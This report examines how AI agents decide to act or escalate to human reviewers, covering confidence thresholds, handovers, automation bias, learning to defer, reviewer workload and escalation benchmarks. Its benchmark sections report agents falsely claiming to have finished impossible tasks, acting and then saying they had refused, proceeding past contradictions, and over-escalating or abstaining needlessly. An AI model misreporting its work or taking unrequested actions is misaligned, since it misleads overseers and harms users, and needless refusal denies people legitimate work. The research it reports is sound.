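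The agent's estimate of its own chance of being right has the same limit. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studies methods that give a range for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as "97% to 99%". To be correct 95% of the time without any assumptions, the ranges must also contain the outcome itself, written as 0% or 100%, at least 95% of the time. "97% to 99%" contains neither, so a method can give ranges like it in at most 5% of cases. An agent's estimate for a particular return may be excellent, but nobody can prove that from past results alone.

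If similar cases have similar outcomes, Lei and Wasserman's method comes close to a guarantee for each case as the data grow. That assumption is often reasonable in medicine but less so in tax, where one extra dollar of income can end a client's right to a credit.

The theorem applies to people too, because it covers any way of learning from past cases. A doctor avoids its limits by making assumptions, for instance about how a drug affects the kidneys. Legally, the doctor must take reasonable care with each patient but doesn't need a proven probability of success. An AI agent could therefore meet the legal standard in every case, but a deployer can't use statistics alone to prove that it does.

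### Guarantees for named groups

A deployer can get a guarantee for each group of cases that it names in advance, such as partnership returns or patients over 75, by calculating a separate cutoff for each group. This works because a group, unlike a new individual, provides repeated observations, as Lei and Wasserman explain. When Vovk used separate cutoffs with the spam filter, the error rates became 5.10% for email and 5.15% for spam.

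Each group needs enough past cases of its own. Vovk suggests at least about 100, but guaranteeing a low error rate requires more. With n past cases in a group, conformal prediction can't usefully guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases in every group.

It would be safer to protect every large group, including those nobody had thought to name. Barber and colleagues studied a 95% guarantee for every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A deployer can achieve this by reducing the overall error rate to 0.5%, because even if all the errors fell on a single group of that size, its error rate would be only 5%. But Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better, so the agent would have to be extremely cautious with everyone.

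They also describe a compromise for overlapping groups, such as women and people over 75. The method finds the cutoff for each group a patient belongs to and uses the most cautious one. This works well if the groups are few or simple compared with the amount of data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists different compromises from other researchers, including guarantees for each group, for each possible answer and for weighted averages of cases. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) also describes relaxed versions of the guarantee for each case.

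A guarantee for each type of return would have revealed the accounting agent's problem with partnerships. But separate guarantees for groups of patients would not help those whose kidney damage is missing from their files, because the deployer can't tell which group they belong in. Choosing the groups also takes the same knowledge of the work as writing a good scope.

### The thresholds that language models already have

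An agent given no threshold will still escalate some cases and act on others. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured the thresholds implicit in these choices, using records of human decisions in five domains. Eight models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, and whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic. Seven of them also predicted which of two films someone would prefer, and six predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash.

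Each test had two steps. The model first read a case, along with a hint about how predictable such cases were (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700), and made a prediction. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju ran most conditions on 250 cases. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and defined its implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. In a separate check with the crash dilemmas, the models escalated at least two-thirds of cases with or without the hint.

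The right-hand column of the table shows how costly an error would have to be to justify each threshold, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse and assuming a perfect reviewer.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
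| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none high enough |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none high enough |

A threshold over 100% means that the model, according to the fitted line, would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The accounting firm needs 99%, so some of these models would sign far too often for it and others would escalate far too often. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. The thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, which come from the same company, differ by 38 points. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

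*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a similar spread on short factual questions. GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B were about equally accurate, at 64% and 65%. Given the option to abstain, GPT-4o did so on 72% of questions and Qwen on 9%. GPT-4o's abstentions were poorly targeted, since they included 65% of the questions it had answered correctly.

To find out how accurate the models believed they were, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and looked for the accuracy at which the same model, with a hint, had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 points on some loans and overestimated itself by as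 much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. These estimates are indirect and assume that the hint did not change how the model weighed the risks.

Overconfidence has the same effect as a lower threshold. If the accounting firm sets a 99% threshold and its agent's estimates are always two percentage points too high, the agent will sign returns that are only 97% likely to be correct. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises as estimates become more biased in either direction.

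### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, so the models should act only when they are at least 75% sure of being right. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
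| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve much. With extra reasoning alone, its predictions got better, but it also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall. The tests of Qwen with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences between conditions mean little. Even in the best result, GPT-5-mini made the wrong choice about one time in eight.

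At first sight, training worked much better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The examples covered hotels, loans and Wikipedia comments, with errors costing from 2 to 50 times as much as escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases in every test, including tests on films, which the examples had not covered.

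Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually something between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates its ability, because when an error costs 50 times as much as a review, almost any made-up figure leads to the right choice. When an error cost only four times as much, the score was 48% to 68%. The training had taught the model to apply the cost rule to an accuracy figure it was given, but not to work out that figure itself, as an agent would need to do on a real tax return, where it gets no such hint.

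The models in this study were also mostly small or old. Qwen3.5-9B, the only one that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained, is small enough to run on a good personal computer, and Mixtral 8x7B dates from 2023. None was among the leading models by late 2026. Their thresholds are therefore a poor guide to a new agent's, but a deployer can use the same procedure to measure that agent's threshold. The tasks were simpler than most consequential work, with two possible answers and a fixed penalty for every error.

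### Applying the threshold outside the model

A deployer can ask the model for an estimate of its confidence and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold, instead of letting the model decide whether to sign. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Models earned one point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining. The penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models hardly changed how often they abstained as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference.

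When Wang and colleagues applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models in their main comparison scored better on very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more. Every score was still below zero, so each model would have done better by abstaining on every question. The software applied the threshold correctly, but the models' confidence was too high. On these questions, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, and its calibration error was about 50 percentage points.

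## What happens after a case is escalated

An agent that escalates a case avoids signing something it may have got wrong, but the client still needs a correct answer. Whether the client gets one depends on what the agent passes on, what it does while it waits, and whether the person who receives the case has the time and skill to settle it.

### What to hand over

Suppose an agent is renewing a woman's prescription for apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and finds a newer prescription for half the dose. If it escalates with only the note "low confidence, please review", the doctor has to start from the beginning. In a useful handover, the agent asks specifically which dose she should be taking. It attaches both prescriptions and her answers. It lists what it has tried, such as asking her why the dose changed, which she didn't know. It explains that it is unsure because the prescriptions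 conflict and it has no doctor's note giving the reason. It also gives the deadline, which is Friday, when her tablets run out.

The doctor needs the original documents as well as a summary. If the agent has misread the file, its summary will repeat the mistake, and the doctor will be no better informed than the consultant who approved Jean Graham's discharge by telephone.

Better handovers between people seem to prevent errors. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) studied nine hospitals that trained junior doctors to hand over children's care in a fixed format, covering how ill the child was, what remained to be done and what to do if things went wrong. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

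It is less clear whether the agent should include its own proposed answer. Doing so saves time but may sway the reviewer. When a mistake would do serious harm, the software could ask the reviewer to record an opinion before seeing the agent's.

### While the case waits

The deployer has to decide in advance what the agent does if nobody replies. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, stops the car if the driver doesn't take over. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system can still steer or brake to avoid a crash while it waits for the driver, and that it turns on the hazard lights when it stops. If the driver still doesn't respond, it calls the emergency services and unlocks the doors.

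If the reviewer doesn't reply, the agent can leave the case unsigned, try a second reviewer well before the deadline, and tell the client that nobody has approved the work yet. It should never treat silence as approval. But doing nothing can cause harm. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, so the agent could direct her to a pharmacist who can give an emergency supply. For a US tax return, it could prepare a request for more time to file, although this doesn't give the client more time to pay.

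### Why the reviewer may be wrong too

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%. Every reading came with a suggestion, so these gaps combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that separated the two effects and found that wrong advice left participants less accurate than they were with no advice.

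Training people about AI does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases. Those who received sound AI advice scored about 85%, while those who received wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73%. Explanations from the AI do not dependably help either, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

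When an agent escalates a case, its warning can direct the reviewer's attention to the wrong place. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed programs with or without an AI's review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the code that the AI's review had flagged. They found more minor faults but did not find more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. If an agent escalates a tax return because of a doubtful deduction, an accountant may check the deduction and overlook a bank account missing from the return.

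Needless escalations teach reviewers that most warnings don't matter. In a 2006 review of studies, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of computerized drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were unimportant, so overriding them was often right, but the habit can carry over to alerts that matter. Reliable automation also makes people less attentive. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row, after which hardly any driver would be ready to brake at the thousandth.

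Reviewers may also lose skill. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopies before and after AI became routine. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. Changes in patients or workload between the two periods may have contributed to the drop. The risk seems greater for new staff. If an agent handles every easy tax return, a junior accountant may never do enough of them to learn what a normal one looks like.

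Finally, the case may reach someone with the wrong expertise. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had about 90% lower odds of being misled. The sample is small, but the result is in the expected direction. Similarly, an accountant who has never prepared a partnership return can sign one but adds little competence to the review.

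### People and AI together

A person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The cases came with the relevant facts already collected, which suits a language model better than a real consultation does. Even so, a doctor who reviewed GPT-4's answers to these cases might have replaced some right ones with wrong ones. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks.

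The clearest benefits come from narrower work. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, software scored each scan for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest, while two read every scan in the comparison group. Among the trial's 105,934 women, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI support. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI-supported group, so the lighter workload did not seem to lead to more missed cancers.

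*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, but they usually caught them, and they made fewer errors with AMIE than without it. Both trials show that AI helped the doctors, but they don't show whether the doctors improved on the AI, because neither compared doctors using AI with the AI working alone.

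*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, published by analytica-world, describes a study that offers better evidence that people and AIs can correct each other. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs, because when the AIs failed, people often knew the answer. The researchers combined separate diagnoses, so nobody could defer to the AIs. A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first loses some of that independence.

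### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold reflects how likely the agent is to make a mistake, but not how likely the reviewer is to make one. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting one return right and a 95% chance on another, which involves foreign income. If they were escalated, the accountant on duty would have an 85% chance of getting the first right, and a specialist would have a 99% chance on the second. With a threshold of 92%, the agent escalates the first and signs the second, so the average chance of a right return is 90%. Doing the reverse would raise it to 94.5%. The cost rule can account for this only if its term for reviewer error varies from case to case.

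"Learning to defer" means training a system to make this comparison. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, judging the system by the final decisions, whoever made them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method that works with any number of possible answers. It needs past cases with the right answer and the human expert's answer. The ideal rule is to defer when:

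chance that the system's best answer is right ≤ chance that the expert is right

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer the system can give. In training, they minimise:

loss = −log P(right answer) − E × log P(defer)

Here P is the probability the system assigns, and E is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the system for favouring the right answer, and the second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best solution to this problem follows the ideal rule.

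A developer could instead train the system alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this wastes a simple system's limited ability. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the system can only separate answers with a straight line. A system trained alone on both groups draws a line that suits neither, whereas one trained together with the rule for deferring leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one well.

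The method extends to several experts. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives each expert a penalty that combines their errors with a fixed amount for consulting them, so a specialist is worth consulting only if they prevent enough mistakes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who change over time. In a test using people's labels for blurry photographs, the system learned to send images to the people better suited to label them, rather than choosing people at random.

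All these methods depend on a record of what each expert decided and whether they were right. A large hospital may have thousands of recorded cases for its radiologists, but a small accounting firm probably won't have enough for each partner. The record can also go out of date. An accountant who was right 99% of the time in October may be right less often in the week before the April filing deadline.

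### CoDoC in medical imaging

The best-known medical example is CoDoC, which Google researchers Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in 2023 in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. They designed it to work with an imaging AI that a hospital already has. For each past patient, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the eventual diagnosis. It learns the range of scores in which the clinicians were more accurate, sends new scans in that range to them, and accepts the AI's answer on the rest. The range need not be centred on 50%. If clinicians are good at finding cancers in scans that the AI scores at 20%, those scans should go to them.

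Breast screening in the UK normally uses two readers, with a further opinion if they disagree. On records from a UK programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than this two-reader system, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But this was a simulation on past cases, in what Google DeepMind (2023) calls "a hypothetical medical setting". The clinicians had read the scans as part of their ordinary work, so the result doesn't show how well they would do if they read only cases an AI had escalated.

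*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* later reported a similar division of labour for liver scarring. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early scarring. Dividing the scans between them reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### Too few reviewers

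Even excellent reviewers can't help with cases they don't have time to review. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 cases a week and escalates 8% of them, or 400. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the deployer needs 100 hours of reviewer time a week. If it has only 60 hours, reviewers can handle 240 cases, and the backlog grows by 160 cases a week.

After four weeks, 640 cases are waiting. If reviewers take them in order, a new case waits about 19 days. A patient who asks for a renewal a week before her tablets run out would go without them for about 12 days. After ten weeks, a new case waits almost seven weeks.

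Reviewers could clear the queue by spending 9 minutes on each case instead of 15, but they would then be approving work they had not properly read. Alternatively, the deployer could lower the threshold so that the agent escalates only 240 cases. The agent would then sign off on another 160 doubtful cases each week, and if one in ten is wrong, that adds 16 errors.

Reducing needless escalations is better but may not be enough. Early in Utah's pilot, doctors judged 31% of Doctronic's escalations needless. At that rate, 124 of the 400 escalations would be needless and take up 31 hours. Even if the agent avoided all of them, the rest would take 69 hours to review, and staff have only 60. The deployer would have to hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases. If 8% of cases are escalated, 60 hours of staff time can support 3,000 cases a week.

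Staffing for exactly 100 hours of review a week would not be enough for the original 5,000 cases either. A week with 440 escalations would leave 10 hours of work undone, and reviewers can't save free time from a quiet week for a busy one. The deployer needs some spare capacity, especially if the cases have short deadlines.

### When responsibility passes to the human

A deployer may want to treat the reviewer as responsible from the moment a case arrives. The same problem is more extreme with self-driving cars, because the human may have only seconds to act. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose rules based on four modes of driving: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. The mode determines whether the computer or the human has primary responsibility for avoiding harm.

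Responsibility can pass from a computer driver to the human if the computer asks them to take over or if they ignore warnings to pay attention. In either case, the human has a ten-second "safe harbor" before the duty of care transfers, as Koopman explains in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) proposes putting such a period into statute, so that a court could not find the human at fault for anything that happens during it. When a human is only supervising the car, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) adds that the car must monitor the driver's attention effectively, and the driver must intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know that they should.

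The United Nations rule that Europe uses for some automated cars also gives drivers ten seconds to take over, but some people need longer. Claims Journal (2017) describes a simulator study in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. In Jurist's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023), Widen and Koopman themselves ask whether a reasonable driver could always take control in time, since a car might hand over when a crash is already unavoidable.

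The reasoning behind Widen and Koopman's rules also applies to a reviewing doctor or accountant, although the rules were written for roads and courts would judge these professionals under ordinary negligence law. A doctor should become responsible for a renewal only after having enough time to read the evidence and act on it. If that takes 15 minutes, a screen that allows ten seconds doesn't transfer responsibility fairly, whatever the deployer's contract provides. The period should start when the doctor opens the case, not when the agent adds it to a queue of 640. If the agent sent the prescription to the pharmacy before the doctor opened the case, the deployer should remain responsible for any harm the doctor can no longer prevent.

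Unlike a driver in a moving car, a reviewer can refuse the task. A doctor who lacks the time or training to review a renewal can leave it unsigned and pass it to someone else, as professional rules on competence would require. It is therefore reasonable to blame a doctor who approves a file without opening it, but much less so if the deployer penalises doctors for refusing or sets a quota they can meet only by approving files unread.

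## Testing whether agents escalate the right cases

A reviewer's time is well spent only if the agent escalates the right cases. Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether it does, because they give an agent no credit for stopping. An agent that guesses a missing figure correctly gets the same score as one that asked for it. In 2026, several research groups built tests that reward an agent for asking or stopping when it should.

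### Pairs of tasks

A tester can start with two copies of a patient's file that differ in one fact. In the first, the pill bottle and the pharmacy record show the same dose, and the agent should renew the prescription. In the second, the doses conflict, and the agent should escalate. If the agent reliably treats the two files differently, the conflict must be the reason. The agent also needs a tool for asking or stopping, and permission to use it. Otherwise, it may fail to escalate only because it has no way to do so.

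The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both files correctly. An agent that always proceeds or always escalates therefore scores zero, and one that flips a coin for each file gets about a quarter of the pairs right.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, show what can happen without a penalty for needless escalation. They ran an automated search through versions of the instructions and control software around GPT-5.5, and kept the version that stopped most reliably on customer-service tasks it could not properly complete. On new tasks of this kind, the selected version and the original each got 8 of 32 right. But the selected version completed only 9 of 32 ordinary tasks, compared with 19 for the original.

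### Precision and recall

Two figures describe how well an agent escalates. Precision is the share of its escalations that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary escalations that it made. The accounting firm's 5,000 tax returns, with all partnership returns escalated, give these counts:

| | Agent's return wrong | Agent's return right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 90 | 60 (needless) | 150 |
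| Signed | 10 (missed) | 4,840 | 4,850 |

precision = 90 / 150 = 60%

recall = 90 / 100 = 90%

Needless escalations lower an agent's precision, and failing to escalate cases that need it lowers its recall. If 2% of cases need escalation, an agent that escalates everything has 100% recall but only 2% precision.

*CURA* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A check at the start rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and none of more than 300 feasible ones, so its precision was 100% and its recall 74%. On each of the seven impossible tasks the check missed, the agent falsely claimed to have finished.

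Precision also depends on how common the cases that need escalation are. Suppose an agent escalates 90% of the cases it should and 5% of the cases it shouldn't. In a test where half the cases need escalation, its precision is about 95%. At a firm where only 2% of cases need it, the same agent's precision is about 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the cases sent to reviewers didn't need to be. A deployer should therefore recalculate precision for its own mix of cases before hiring reviewers.

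### HiL-Bench

The best-known test of when agents ask for help is Scale AI's *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Experts took 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks and planted three to five "blockers" in each, which are gaps that the agent can resolve only by asking. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as the definition of "quick" in a question about "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for northern California schools that names southern ones.

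Each blocker had to be realistic, rooted in the original task and serious enough to make the result wrong. It also needed a single definite answer that the agent could not guess, find in the files or work out from another blocker's answer. The reviewers rejected gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times. Elfeki and colleagues then checked that models solved at most 5% of the tasks without asking, and that at least one model solved about 90% when given all the answers.

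The agent can put questions to a simulated human. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The Ask-F1 score combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of blockers that the agent resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This average stays low if either figure is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%.

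The table shows the share of tasks that each of the four models tested solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied and then when the model had to ask for them.

| Model | Database, answers supplied | Database, must ask | Code, answers supplied | Code, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
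| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

Across both kinds of task, the models solved 75% to 89% when given the answers and 4% to 24% when they had to ask for them. Gemini had the highest figure and GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest.

The fall is partly due to strict scoring, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task. Claude resolved 62% of the blockers in the database questions, which have about four each. If it had found each one independently, it would have found all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62^4), and would have done so at least once in three attempts on 38% of questions. That matches its actual score. The same calculation gives Gemini's score of 34%, but its result for GPT-5.4-Pro is far too low. An agent can therefore notice most of the gaps in its instructions and still fail most of its tasks. This strictness is reasonable for a sign-off, since one wrong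 assumption can spoil a whole tax return.

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Most gaps became visible only during the work. Claude found 63% of the blockers in the database questions when it had the database, but only 11% when it saw just the wording of the questions. A deployer that lets an agent ask questions only at the start will miss most of what the agent could have noticed.

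HiL-Bench has one important weakness as a test of escalation. Every task contains blockers, so an agent is always right to ask something. Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would proceed without asking when its instructions are complete.

### Other tools and newer models

The software around a model also affects whether it asks the user questions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%. Both tools have a built-in way to ask questions, but the agents rarely used it, and some of the tools discourage questions once the agent has begun writing code.

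Better instructions helped, but not equally. When Trinh and colleagues told Codex that it must ask and would otherwise fail, it solved 53% of the tasks. The same instruction raised Claude Code only to 12%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code, and its best result was 15%. A deployer therefore has to test the model, software and instructions it will use, and test again when any of them changes. The test should also include some tasks with no missing information, because telling an agent to ask can only help its score when every task has something to ask about.

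Newer models do much better in the original set-up. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. Their margins of error are over four points, so their order could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon 50.3%, so a generally strong model isn't always good at asking.

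Some of the rise in scores may not reflect better judgement. Scale Labs now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3% on the leaderboard but at 24% in the text below it, which suggests that the test conditions have changed. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may also have trained on them. The leading model still failed a fifth of the tasks in all three attempts.

Current models do less well on a harder test. *FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 49 real customer projects that each took engineers more than a month. The unstated requirements, such as a warehouse's rule that different batches of one product count as mixed stock, come from the engineers' discussions with customers. GPT-6 Astra's questions covered about 84% of these requirements, the best result, but only 37% of its questions were relevant to any of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered less than half of the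 requirements. The relevance figures are probably somewhat too low, since a sensible question counts as irrelevant if the engineers never needed to ask it.

### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces, where they could send emails, move money or change bookings. One task in each pair is sound, and the other has a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, either by refusing or by asking for clarification. For tasks that call for an action, software checks whether the agent took it, and a language model judges whether the agent's final message said it had stopped.

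The reasons to stop fall into eight scenarios. An agent can detect five of them from its instructions and list of tools, and the other three only during the work. The right-hand column gives the average share of pairs that 17 models handled correctly.

| Scenario | When the agent can detect it | Pairs handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | Before starting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | Before starting | 39% |
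| Conflicting instructions | Before starting | 33% |
| High-stakes action | Before starting | 36% |
| Necessary tool unavailable | Before starting | 67% |
| Tool failure | During the work | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | During the work | 28% |
| Newly discovered risk | During the work | 55% |

The agents did worst with conflicting evidence, one of the situations in which Utah requires Doctronic's AI to escalate. They did best when they lacked a tool, perhaps because they can't do the work without it, whereas they can ignore a conflict and carry on.

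Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall scores, at 59.5% and 59.4%, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%. Gemini handled 90.5% of the sound tasks correctly and 65.4% of those where it should have stopped. Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. A deployer worried about missed escalations would prefer Claude, and one short of reviewers might prefer Gemini. Models that were good at completing a task were, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the paired task where they should have stopped, so a high score on an ordinary benchmark doesn't imply good escalation.

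The failures also differ in how much harm they could do. When agents should have stopped, they did so and explained why in about 60% of runs. In 18%, they took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 20%, they went ahead. In the remaining 2.6%, they acted and then said they had refused or needed clarification. For example, seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. The agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when they were only writing a report.

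Liu and colleagues tested each model on each task only once, and they tested no model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra. AI generated the tasks and workplaces, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed.

### From noticing a problem to doing the right thing

An agent can notice a problem and still fail to escalate it properly. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 64 command-line tasks that it should not have completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. It identified the obstacle in 54 tasks (84%). In 26 (41%), it also avoided inventing a result, stopped in the required way and gave the right reason. A test that checks only for signs of doubt in an agent's reasoning would therefore make the agent appear much safer than it is.

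The agent also has to choose the right kind of escalation. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tested this with eight sets of four closely matched requests. In one set, a table shows gross and net revenue for the first three quarters. The model should answer a question about net revenue in the second quarter. If the question says only "revenue", the model should ask which kind. If the user wants a change to a spreadsheet that the model can't open, it should request access. If the user asks for fourth-quarter revenue based only on the table, it should decline, because neither asking a question nor getting access would help.

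Unlu tried four sets of instructions on one unnamed model. The table covers the 24 requests that the model should not have answered straight away.

| Instructions | Answered anyway | Chose the right alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 10 | 11 |
| Choose one of the four actions | 2 | 22 |
| Choose an action and state confidence | 0 | 14 |
| Complete a checklist, then choose an action | 2 | 22 |

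When the model had to state its confidence, it never answered when it shouldn't have, but it often declined when asking a question or requesting access would have solved the problem. An agent can use a low confidence score to decide not to sign, but not to decide whether to write to the client, ask for a document or find a specialist. Naming the options for the model helped as much as giving it a longer checklist.

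The correct answers were in the same session as the model's responses, so Unlu treats the scores as upper limits. The audit covered one model and 32 requests, so it is better evidence that the wording matters than of how often agents get these choices right.

### Missing information and missing skill

These tests mostly measure whether an agent notices that something is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. An accountant also has to recognise a return that is complete and clear but too difficult for them. An agent that always asks about missing documents could still confidently misapply a partnership tax rule.

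Some tests deliberately exclude this second problem. Elfeki and colleagues chose tasks that strong models could solve once they had the answers, so that failures would reflect poor judgement about asking. *JarvisBench* (2026) included a task only if the agent's failure could be attributed to a missing human decision, and not just to difficulty. These choices make sense for studying how agents ask questions, but they make a good score weak evidence that an agent knows the limits of its skill. Li and colleagues show that the two problems can occur together, since even agents with complete information fell short of the engineers' work on average.

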